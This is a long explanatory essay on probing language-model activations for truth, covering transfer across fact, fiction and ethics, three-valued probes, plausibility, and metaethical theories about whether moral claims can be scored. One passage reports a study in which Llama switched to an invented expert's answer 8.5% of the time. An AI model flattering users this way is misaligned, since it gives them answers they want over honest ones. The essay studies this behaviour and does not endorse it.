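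The researchers averaged the activations over the reply at layer 33 and fitted a logistic-regression probe to each set. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind and also worked well on the other four kinds. The definitional probe, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical statements. A probe trained on ordinary facts could therefore separate true claims about Peter Pan and Captain America from false ones.

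The setup probably overstates how well the probes transfer, though only a little. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by how well the probes transferred among these same sets. Many of the false claims also contain "not" or "cannot", so a probe that responded only to negation would transfer from one set to another. They varied the false claims to prevent this, changing a number or a name in some of them. The ethical set is also somewhat reassuring, because its correct replies contain "not" whenever the action is acceptable. A classifier trained only on the wording, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would show how much of the problem remains.

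### Where the transfer stopped

The probes did much worse on sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues recorded Llama's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an introduction from an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who said which answer they believed. Llama switched to the expert's answer 8.5% of the time. The dataset counts each switch as a lie and pairs it with an honest case in which the same expert named Llama's original answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 here, close to guessing.

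Some of these switches may not have been lies. A professor's opinion is evidence, and Llama switched more often when it had been less confident, as an honestly persuaded person would. If Llama changed its assessment, a good truth probe should have scored the new answer as true, which would count as an error under the labels.

The probes also failed on Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set, which puts plain true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers label the true statements as lies. With those labels, a probe that followed actual-world truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the expected answer would be near 1. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth again scored about 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on the inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five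 kinds, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. It had presumably learned some actual-world truth with the labels reversed.

A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best probe for that set. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data miss it.

However, more varied training data can produce either a probe for truth or a probe for what the situation calls for, depending on how the designer labels the data. The joint probe has to score "Paris is in France" high as an ordinary reply and low as the words of someone pretending to be dishonest, so it can't be tracking actual-world truth. Lampinen and colleagues, and Jayabahu, also added inverted examples to their training data, but they kept the real facts as labels, and their probes then followed the real facts.

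A joint probe's success also doesn't show that the model has one common feature. For example, one number in the activations could be +1 for true facts, −1 for false ones, and always 0 for the sycophancy questions. Another could be +1 for honest answers, −1 for sycophantic ones, and always 0 for the facts. A probe that adds the two numbers would classify both sets perfectly, even though the model represents nothing that they share. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones.

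### When two directions give the same scores

Probes for different kinds of truth tend to have directions nearly at right angles to each other. Ying and colleagues show that this doesn't imply that models represent these truths separately, although some researchers have concluded that they do. The activations Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200 of them. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions without changing any score.

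Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. For probe directions a and b it is

(aᵀ Σ b) / √(aᵀ Σ a × bᵀ Σ b),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each pair of dimensions varies together. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01 and no covariance, and let a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the directions look almost opposite. The weighted version is (100 − 0.09) / (100 + 0.09), or about 0.998.

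The top line of the formula is the covariance between the two probes' scores (before σ squeezes them between 0 and 1), and the bottom line is the product of their standard deviations, so the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This explains why it predicts transfer so well. If a probe fitted to fiction separates fictional statements almost perfectly, and a probe fitted to facts gives those statements nearly the same scores, the facts probe must separate them too. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (an R² of 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

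This corrects the argument from angles, but it doesn't help with unsettled statements. To calculate the similarity, we need a probe already fitted to the new kind of statement. Fitting one requires labels, which nobody has for statements about how an untossed coin will land.

### Does the model use the general direction?

Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. When they erased the information that separates true from false in one set, new probes for that set performed at chance. New probes for the other sets still worked on their own sets, and transferred to some sets but not others. After the researchers removed the directions common to all the sets, some remaining directions worked for definitional, empirical and fictional statements together, and others worked for only one kind. They call this the truthfulness spectrum,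 because the directions range from very general to very specific. On this evidence, facts and fiction share several directions but not all of them.

A model may not rely on a property that can be read from its activations. To test this, the team paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the activations at layer 15 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far this shifted the model towards the correct answer.

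On average, the specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 (a log-odds change of +0.05), while the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93 (−0.07). The log-odds changes were larger where the model was already most confident in the correct answer, at roughly +0.10 and −0.11. The directions that helped did so mainly by making the wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both correct and wrong answers more likely, but raised the wrong ones more.

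Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction may be good for monitoring a model but bad for changing its behaviour. Their experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the general direction represents the model's own view. It works across the most datasets, but the model didn't use it as a sign of which answer was correct. However, the effects are small, and the test used only factual questions. The general direction also contained some information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

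### A probe with a third answer

The probes described so far must place every statement on a line from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model often lacks good grounds for either label. They call a statement true for a model if its probability, given the model's knowledge, is above a threshold, false if the probability of its negation is above a threshold, and "neither" otherwise. With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.95 is true, one with 0.1 is false because its negation has a probability of 0.9, and one with 0.5 is neither.

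They blame the weaknesses of existing probes on three assumptions:

- Truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, so evidence against truth is automatically evidence for falsehood.
- Human labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on any map, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no view for a probe to find.
- The last token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop.

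Their own probe, sAwMIL, drops all three. It treats a sentence as a bag of tokens, only a few of which need to carry the signal.

1. Train a linear classifier on whole bags to find the tokens that best distinguish, say, true sentences from all others.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, provided they come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia".
3. Train a second linear classifier on the tokens kept.
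4. Repeat this for false sentences and for neither, and convert the three scores into probabilities that sum to one.

A final step, conformal prediction, replaces the probabilities with a set of labels that should contain the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. The set may be just "true", "true or neither" when the probe is unsure, or empty when the sentence resembles nothing in the data used to set the cut-offs. The guarantee only covers new statements drawn the same way as that data, so a 90% guarantee for statements about cities doesn't extend to counterfactuals.

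Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated sentences with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as examples of statements that are neither true nor false. In 16 open models, they found a signal for these sentences distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood. The truth and falsehood signals were not opposites of each other. The common kinds of probe sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

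A feature based on de Finetti's three values would need this sort of classifier, but this one's third value means something else. De Finetti's "void" depends on the world, since the conditional about the die is void when the die lands on an odd number, whereas "neither" depends on what the model knows. A model should have no more reason to expect an even than an odd number of hairs on Caesar's head, so that sentence comes out as neither, although it is presumably true or false. Ann's coin also comes out as neither, perhaps because there is no fact to know. A third answer is still better than a forced verdict, but it can't distinguish missing knowledge from a missing truth value. And because the training examples all contain made-up names, the probe might be detecting unfamiliar words. Sentences like the one about Caesar would be a good test of that, since all their words are familiar.

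### Moving the boundary

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same probe to study two kinds of "neither" statement: the made-up sentences and statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. They trained the probe to separate true statements from everything else in 16 models. They then relabelled one kind of "neither" statement as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its verdicts changed on test statements that really are true. As a control, they repeated this with random numbers that had the same average and spread as real activations.

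| Newly labelled "true" | City locations | Uses of medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sentences | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The made-up sentences caused by far the most disruption. For word definitions, where the made-up ones include "Dostab is a scencer", most of the changes were true statements that the retrained probe no longer classified as true. Dies and colleagues take this to show that a model's familiarity with the content matters more than the form of the sentence.

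Some of the difference comes from unequal numbers of examples. The word-definition data contain 3,500 made-up sentences and fewer than 2,500 true ones, so made-up sentences formed most of the "true" class after relabelling. The medicine data allow a fairer comparison because the numbers of made-up and fictional statements are closer, at 1,000 and 804. The made-up statements still caused about nine times as many changes.

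The distances between the groups of activations explain why. For cities, the average distance from the true statements was 0.40 for false ones, 0.58 for made-up ones, 1.37 for random numbers and 2.28 for fictional ones. The made-up statements lie close to the true and false ones, so a probe can't reclassify them without also reclassifying real facts. The fictional statements are further from the true ones than random numbers are, so a linear probe can put them on either side of the boundary with little effect on how it classifies the rest. Small changes in the fiction row therefore mean that a model's activations mark fiction clearly enough for the designer to label it either way, not that the models represent fiction as untrue.

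### Two ways to label Peter Pan

Ying and colleagues chose one of these options, and Dies and colleagues chose the other. The table shows the same sentences labeled both ways, including two about Superman's home town.

| Statement | Ying and colleagues | Dies and colleagues, original labels | Dies and colleagues, all fiction relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | true | true | true |
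| Peter Pan can fly. | true | not true | true |
| Smallville is located in Kansas. | true | not true | true |
| Smallville is located in Virginia. | false | not true | true |

Dies and colleagues also tried a fourth scheme, in which only statements that are correct within their story count as true. It agrees with Ying and colleagues on all four sentences. For cities and word definitions, it changed even fewer verdicts than relabelling all fiction did. One could also defend a scheme based only on the real world, in which "Peter Pan cannot fly" is true because someone who doesn't exist cannot fly.

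We can't use accuracy on plain facts to decide which labelling scheme is right. For cities, relabelling all the fictional statements changed the classification of only about 1% of true statements about real cities. Two probes can therefore classify statements about real cities almost identically but differ on Smallville because their designers labelled it differently.

Fiction can lie far from fact in one study while probes transfer easily between them in the other, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores within a test set. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to "Paris is the capital of France", 0.05 to "Berlin is the capital of France", 0.30 to "Peter Pan can fly" and 0.10 to "Peter Pan cannot fly". Its AUROC is 1 on both the facts and the fiction, yet a user who treats scores above 0.5 as true would conclude that Peter Pan can't fly. Good transfer shows that the probe ranks fictional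 truths above fictional falsehoods, but not how fictional truths score relative to real ones. To find that out, researchers would have to put facts and fiction in one test set and report the scores themselves.

### Statements that need working out

A model can recall nearly all of these statements or check them in one easy step. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed and made the statements harder. Their probe, trained on two-city sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", was almost perfect on new sentences with two cities. On lists of five cities its AUROC was about 0.6, and even a probe trained on five-city lists reached only about 0.75. Adding a third city caused most of the drop, probably because a list of two needs no real counting. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, reached only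 about 0.65 on sums with three.

The model may not have worked out the answers. Llama 3.1 8B read each statement once, without writing down intermediate steps, and the labels came from the correct answers rather than from what the model would have said. If it never counted the cities, a probe had no answer to find. The result would then reflect a limit of a small model more than a limit of truth directions, and a larger model might do better. But any probe that reads a bare counterfactual faces the same problem. For example, working out what Ben would have scored with six hours of study takes more arithmetic than any of these sums.

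The choice of layer also matters. Truth became readable in early layers for simple facts and in much later ones for arithmetic and counting, so no single layer was best for everything. The layer can also affect how many truth directions researchers think there are. Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, one that works for all sentences and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each dimension explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two dimensions are a stage in the model's processing.

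Instructions can make a model's representations of different kinds of truth more similar. Probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple facts about cities when the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct, but not when it contained only the statement. Even with the question, they failed on the counting tasks.

How well a truth direction works also seems to depend on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single direction with a probe that could use all the activations, in a set of small models. The single direction fell further behind the probe when a model couldn't produce a larger share of the facts. A truth direction may therefore work worst on questions the model can't answer, which are the ones where people would most like to have it.

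### Truth or plausibility?

True statements also tend to be more plausible than false ones, and models represent plausibility too. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences about events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they subtracted one category's average activations from the other's, which is how mass-mean probing finds a truth direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting directions classified new sentences at least as accurately as the probabilities the model gave those sentences, and often much more accurately.

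The directions also matched human opinion closely. Only 5% of people said it was possible to clean a cloud. Gemma 2 9B's plausibility directions predicted 9%, while the probability of the sentence predicted 57%. People were divided on whether it was possible to stay awake for five days, with 53% saying it was. The directions predicted 67%.

Lepori and colleagues didn't test truth probes, so their results only raise the possibility that such probes track plausibility. Results on fiction provide some evidence against this. A boy can't fly in the real world, so a probe that tracked plausibility would score "Peter Pan cannot fly" above "Peter Pan can fly". Plausibility doesn't distinguish the Captain America pair, since his real name could as easily be Tony Stark as Steve Rogers. Probes trained on ordinary facts nevertheless did well on fiction overall, though Ying and colleagues don't report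 separate results for the fantastical sentences. The probes may instead be responding to what people commonly write, since "Peter Pan can fly" is surely more common than its negation.

The difference between truth and plausibility is hardest to see in counterfactuals, because a model has no record of an event that didn't happen. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" describes an ordinary sequence of events, so a plausibility feature would rightly score it high. If the feature responded mainly to the striking and the lighting, it might also give a high score to "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit". A useful test set would contain many pairs like this, along with surprising truths such as "An octopus has three hearts" and unsurprising falsehoods such as "An octopus has one heart".

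## What could a truth feature report on moral claims?

Researchers can label "An octopus has three hearts" as true because biologists have dissected octopuses, but they have no comparable way to check "It is wrong to break a promise just because keeping it has become inconvenient". Philosophers' theories about moral claims imply different outputs for a truth feature, and some imply that no number would be right.

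### Five theories about the promise

Moral realists hold that some moral sentences are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In 1903, G. E. Moore took goodness to be a simple property that science can't study. Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that goodness is more like health, a cluster of natural properties that we can learn about through observation and argument. On either account, a truth feature should treat the promise sentence like a hard question in history and output a credence, presumably close to 1. If Boyd is right, some moral sentences may be settled.

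J. L. Mackie agreed in 1977 that moral sentences are meant to state facts, but he thought there were no such facts. On his account, to call an act wrong is to say that a requirement against it binds people whatever they want, and he thought nothing in the world could be a requirement like that. Philosophers call this view error theory. If it is right, the promise sentence is false in the same way as "This amulet is cursed", and a truth feature should score it near 0. Realists often reply that "You ought to believe what your evidence supports" also seems to bind people whatever they want, so someone who rejects moral requirements for Mackie's reason should apparently reject that one too.

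Expressivists deny that moral sentences state facts. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that telling someone he acted wrongly in stealing money adds no fact to the statement that he stole it. Calling the act wrong only shows the speaker's disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. Disapproval isn't true or false, so on this view the feature should give the promise sentence no score. Even 0.5 would be a mistake if users read it as "as likely true as not".

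On a relativist view, an act is wrong only relative to some moral code. Gilbert Harman, who defended relativism from 1975 onwards, compared wrongness with motion. A passenger on a train is moving relative to the ground but not relative to her seat, and there is no further question about whether she is really moving. A truth feature would therefore need a moral code as a second input, unless the designer wrote the code into the sentence. "According to the moral code that most Britons accept, it is wrong to break a promise for convenience" is a settled statement, because a survey could check it. The usual objection is that if a Briton calls an act wrong and somebody with a different code calls it fine, relativism allows both to be right, although they seem to be contradicting each other.

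Paul Horwich argued in 1990 for minimalism, a theory about truth rather than morality. It holds that there is nothing more to truth than the fact that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and so on for every other statement. Calling the promise sentence true then adds nothing to saying that it is wrong to break a promise for convenience. Anyone who thinks it is wrong should call the sentence true, and an expressivist can too. Simon Blackburn developed this combination of expressivism and minimalism under the name quasi-realism. Under minimalism, the designer cannot say which score is correct without taking a moral position. A feature meant to report the model's own view would output whatever moral view the model has.

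It may be hard to express that view as one number. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that moral judgements vary both in how sure we are and in how bad we think the act is. Someone can be certain that taking a pen from the office is slightly wrong, but only half convinced that eating meat is wrong, while thinking it is very wrong if it is wrong at all. Their credence should be higher for the pen, but a feature that responds to the strength of disapproval might well score the meat higher. Smith raised this as a problem for expressivists, since disapproval seems to have only one kind of strength, but it is also a practical problem for anyone who trains a probe on the word "wrong".

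### "Wrong", "not wrong" and "permissible"

Under error theory, "It is permissible to break a promise for convenience" is false too, since no moral rule permits it. The sentence would be true if "permissible" just meant "not wrong". Error theorists usually resist this reading because it would commit them to saying that everything is permissible, which sounds like a moral view in its own right, and an unattractive one. They can still accept "It is not the case that breaking a promise for convenience is wrong", just as someone who doesn't believe in curses can deny that an amulet is cursed without calling it blessed.

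The choice of contrast pair therefore matters as much here as the choice between the two negations did for Ann's coin. The table shows the CCS loss for a probe that outputs exactly what each theory implies, with "wrong" and "permissible" as the contrast pair.

| Theory | "wrong" | "permissible" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, if the act really is wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Error theory | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
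| Expressivism without moral truth, scored as 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relativism, for a code that forbids the act | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Minimalism, for someone who thinks the act is wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

If we replace "permissible" with "it is not the case that it is wrong", the error theorist's scores become 0 and 1 and the loss falls to zero.

A sensible model might also be unsure which theory is right. Suppose it has 80% credence that there are moral facts and 20% credence in error theory, and is 95% confident that breaking the promise is wrong if there are moral facts. Its credence in "wrong" should be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and its credence in "permissible" 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. These sum to 0.80, and the missing 0.20 is its credence in error theory. The CCS loss for this pair is about 0.04, compared with less than 0.01 for scores of 0.95 and 0.05, so CCS would favour a probe that leaves out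 the model's doubts about whether there are moral facts.

Error theory is also a problem for tests that use labels. If Mackie is right, every "This is not wrong" in Ying and colleagues' ethical set is true and every "This is wrong" is false, whatever the action. A perfect truth feature would then have an AUROC of about 0.5 on a balanced set of this kind, and researchers would probably discard the feature.

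### Moral sentences inside "if" clauses

Expressivism has a well-known difficulty with sentences that mention wrongness without condemning anything. Peter Geach set it out in the 1960s, drawing on a point by Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege-Geach problem. His example was about getting one's little brother to do something bad. A version for promises would be:

1. If it is wrong to break a promise for convenience, it is wrong to get your brother to break one for convenience.
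2. It is wrong to break a promise for convenience.
3. So it is wrong to get your brother to break one for convenience.

This argument is plainly valid. But someone who asserts line 1 has not disapproved of anything, and might think breaking promises is fine. If the meaning of "wrong" in line 2 is the disapproval it expresses, then "wrong" seems to mean something else in line 1. The argument would then rest on an ambiguity, like one that uses "bank" for the side of a river in one premise and for a place to keep savings in the next.

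Blackburn replied in 1984 that line 1 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. The speaker disapproves of anyone who disapproves of breaking promises but doesn't disapprove of getting a brother to break them. Someone who accepts lines 1 and 2 but rejects line 3 then has the combination they disapprove of. Critics answered that this makes the person a hypocrite, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion is a failure of logic.

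Allan Gibbard's reply, from 1990, comes closer to ordinary logic. He paired each way the facts might be with a complete system of norms, and let a sentence's content be the set of pairs on which it holds. With two acts to consider, there are four systems of norms:

| System of norms | Line 2 holds | Line 1 holds | Line 3 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids both acts | yes | yes | yes |
| Forbids only breaking a promise | yes | no | no |
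| Forbids only getting your brother to | no | yes | yes |
| Forbids neither | no | yes | no |

The top row is the only one where lines 1 and 2 both hold, and line 3 holds there too, so the argument is valid. We could also assign probabilities to the rows and use them to calculate a probability for each sentence. But for the expressivist, no row is the correct one, so it is unclear what giving a row a probability of 0.7 would mean.

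Negation raises a further problem for expressivism, which Nicholas Unwin pressed around 2000. Ann may not think that breaking the promise is wrong, she may think that breaking it is not wrong, or she may think that *not* breaking it is wrong. Disapproval covers only the first and third cases, since she can fail to disapprove of breaking the promise or can disapprove of keeping it. The expressivist needs another attitude, such as tolerance, for the second case, and then has to explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of an act and tolerate it. In 2008 Mark Schroeder worked out a reply on which thinking an act wrong is being in favour of blaming people for it, which leaves room for being in favour of not blaming them. He found that the account then had to cover ordinary factual sentences in the same way, and he thought this made expressivism very unpromising.

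A probe could have the same problem. If its direction runs from strong disapproval to no disapproval, it will give the same score to an act the model doesn't evaluate and an act the model classes as acceptable. It may also score line 1 as if someone had condemned promise-breaking, because line 1 contains the words of that condemnation. Researchers can test for this by comparing the probe's scores for a moral sentence on its own and after "if".

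If the feature abstains on moral sentences, it still needs a rule for sentences that mix moral and factual claims. "Either Paris is in France or it is wrong to break promises" seems true whatever we think about promises, and "Ann stole the money, which was wrong" is at least partly mistaken if Ann stole nothing. Gibbard's pairs of facts and norms are one of the few worked-out proposals for handling such sentences.

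### What the ETHICS labels record

Designers usually avoid these disputes by taking labels from people. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known source, ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, crowdworkers wrote short scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and others in which the narrator does not. Five other workers labelled each scenario, and it was kept if at least four agreed. Hendrycks and colleagues took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong, keeping posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

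So the label reflects what most people would say in a particular group, mainly English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Hendrycks and colleagues define commonsense morality as the standards that most people intuitively accept, and they describe the task as predicting whether people would react positively or negatively to a scenario. When they tested GPT-3 on justice and duty, they asked it whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable.

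Accuracy on these labels can't separate moral truth from common opinion. If the majority is right about every scenario in the set, a feature that tracks moral truth and one that tracks majority opinion will both score 100%. If the majority is wrong about one scenario in twenty, the opinion feature will still score 100% and the truth feature only 95%. No result would favour the truth feature. The AUROCs that Ying and colleagues report for ethical replies have the same limitation.

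*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a benchmark for ethics would need a ground truth about ethical claims, and that AI researchers have assumed that one exists. It recommends talking about values instead and saying whose values they are. This is good advice for someone who wants a model to predict what a community will object to. A moral realist would reply that a community can be wrong, so describing its values doesn't tell us whether a moral claim is true.

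The realist can also reply that when nearly everyone who thinks about a case gives it the same label, their agreement is some evidence that the label is right, as it is with eyewitnesses. Suppose each of five workers has a 70% chance of judging a scenario correctly, independently of the others, and we start at even odds. If four call the act wrong and one disagrees, the odds that it is wrong are (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If 95 out of 100 such workers agreed, there would be almost no doubt.

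The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the workers judge independently. If all five repeat what they learned growing up in similar places, their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion, and the probability stays near 70%. Reddit voters are even less independent, because they vote on each other's comments. In a small check on this, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India label each short test scenario, and the majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the differences came from idioms and misunderstandings. Agreement between countries is somewhat better evidence than agreement within one, but people in many societies have agreed for centuries on things we now think were terribly wrong, such as that owning slaves was acceptable.

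The realist's reply seems right, and it justifies using the labels as evidence about clear cases. But it gives no reason to think that a probe that fits those cases would match the truth rather than opinion where the two differ. This is hard to test on the set that Hendrycks and colleagues built, because they filtered out the cases on which people disagree. They separately collected about 1,000 contested scenarios, where the vote was within ten points of an even split. They also trained three models on the clear cases, but the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether a scenario was clear or contested, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.69. Those models are now very old, but the contested set would still be useful for testing probes.

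We can detect some mistakes without knowing any moral truths. One of the old models gave a 55% probability that it was clearly wrong to advise a woman called Lauren to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", and 46% when her name was Ruth. Realists, relativists and expressivists nearly all accept that two acts can't differ in wrongness unless they differ in some other way that matters, and a name doesn't matter here. So at least one probability is mistaken on almost any theory.

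Researchers can also ask for the reasons behind moral judgements. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) starts from ETHICS scenarios but collects new judgements from people and models, and for some parts also asks which moral principles each judgement is based on. This can reveal when a model gives the same label as people for different reasons. The reasons people give are also opinions, so they add detail to a judgement without showing whether it is correct.

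### What moral probes detect

Several recent studies look for morality in language models' activations, and most of them detect the topic of a text rather than a judgment of right or wrong. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small open models, one for each category in Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probe for care, for example, learned to separate sentences about care or harm from neutral sentences of similar length and structure.

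The six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine of 0.26 (right angles would give 0). The average for a comparable set of non-moral concepts was 0.013, so the moral directions seem to share something. The evidence is a little weak because each probe fitted 2,049 numbers to only 64 sentences. More importantly, a kind act and a cruel one both belong under care, so a high score on the care direction doesn't show whether the act is wrong. Probes for dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, detected them with 94% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the moral tension without yet resolving it into a judgement. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moral foundations lie along separable linear axes, which also describe subject matter.

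Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, come closer to the verdict itself. They start from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes this answer could be responding to moral content, to judgements of any kind about how people should behave, or just to the word "morally". To separate these, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words:

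- **Moral:** comforting or mocking a child who is crying at a playground.
- **Prudence:** inspecting or forgetting a tent before going camping for the first time.
- **Etiquette:** greeting or avoiding the host on arriving at a party.

Other pairs concerned taste or the quality of evidence, and a control group described things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Liga and colleagues showed every pair to 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once just by "is".

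They measured the effect of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones:

1. Run the model on the "comforting" and "mocking" versions. Score each by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "right", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".
2. Run the "mocking" version again, but replace the output of one head with its output from the "comforting" run. The change in the score is that head's effect.
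3. Repeat this for every head, and divide the size of each effect by the total for all heads. This gives each head's share.

They had already used different pairs to pick out ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers. If these heads were specific to morality, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The table gives the ratio of the shares, averaged over the models.

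| Pairs compared | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral against other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral against descriptions of things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Other norms against descriptions of things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Other norms against good or bad luck for a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The 97.5% intervals on the top row are narrow, at 0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96. So the heads that produce a moral verdict contribute about as much when the model judges a rude guest or a careless camper. Their role may be even broader. The last row uses pairs such as winning and losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has done anything wrong. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on judgements of conduct. Language models rather than people checked these pairs, so this result is somewhat less certain.

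When the prompt included the word "morally", removing the ten heads' contribution weakened the preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Liga and colleagues also added the average difference between acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral pairs to the activations. This made moral verdicts more favourable too, in all 14 models.

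A different method, the sparse autoencoder, gave a less encouraging result. It rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers often name the items after the texts that activate them. In one small Llama model, 91 items that seemed to be moral were mostly detecting the word "morally". When Liga and colleagues changed the last word of moral prompts from "morally" to "typically", the items' average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007. It rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts when the last word became "morally".

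The models can identify which standard is involved. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance. But this ability had little effect on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, removing the direction for moral words lowered the moral preference by only 2 to 11%, and in seven of them the drop was specific to moral pairs.

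Liga and colleagues studied verdicts on acts and didn't test a truth probe, but their results suggest an error that such a probe could make. It might detect whether the act is good or bad instead of whether the sentence about it is true. Crossing the acts with the verdicts separates the two:

| Sentence | The act | Common opinion of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mocking a crying child is wrong. | bad | true |
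| Mocking a crying child is not wrong. | bad | false |
| Comforting a crying child is wrong. | good | false |
| Comforting a crying child is not wrong. | good | true |

On a balanced set like this, a probe that detects only how good the act is would have an AUROC of 0.5. Probes trained on ordinary facts did well on the ethical replies used by Ying and colleagues, which have this form, so these probes probably detect something about how well the verdict fits the act.

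An expressivist might welcome the finding that models use the same mechanism to judge theft, bad manners and bad luck, since this looks more like having attitudes than tracking a special class of facts. But a realist can accept it too, because a system could use one general mechanism to recognise many kinds of good and bad. The evidence is also limited to short English phrases and models that are small by current standards. When Liga and colleagues had the models choose between two options instead of completing a sentence, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

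### How much moral judgements move with the context

A feature can report the model's own moral view only if that view is reasonably stable. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 302 dilemmas in which the model has to keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They changed the descriptions in three ways, by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning the strangers into the narrator's family. They asked each of 22 models about every version 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options, and measured how much each change raised or lowered the probability of breaking the rule from the original version.

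Nearly all the models' answers shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models whose answers most strongly favored the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

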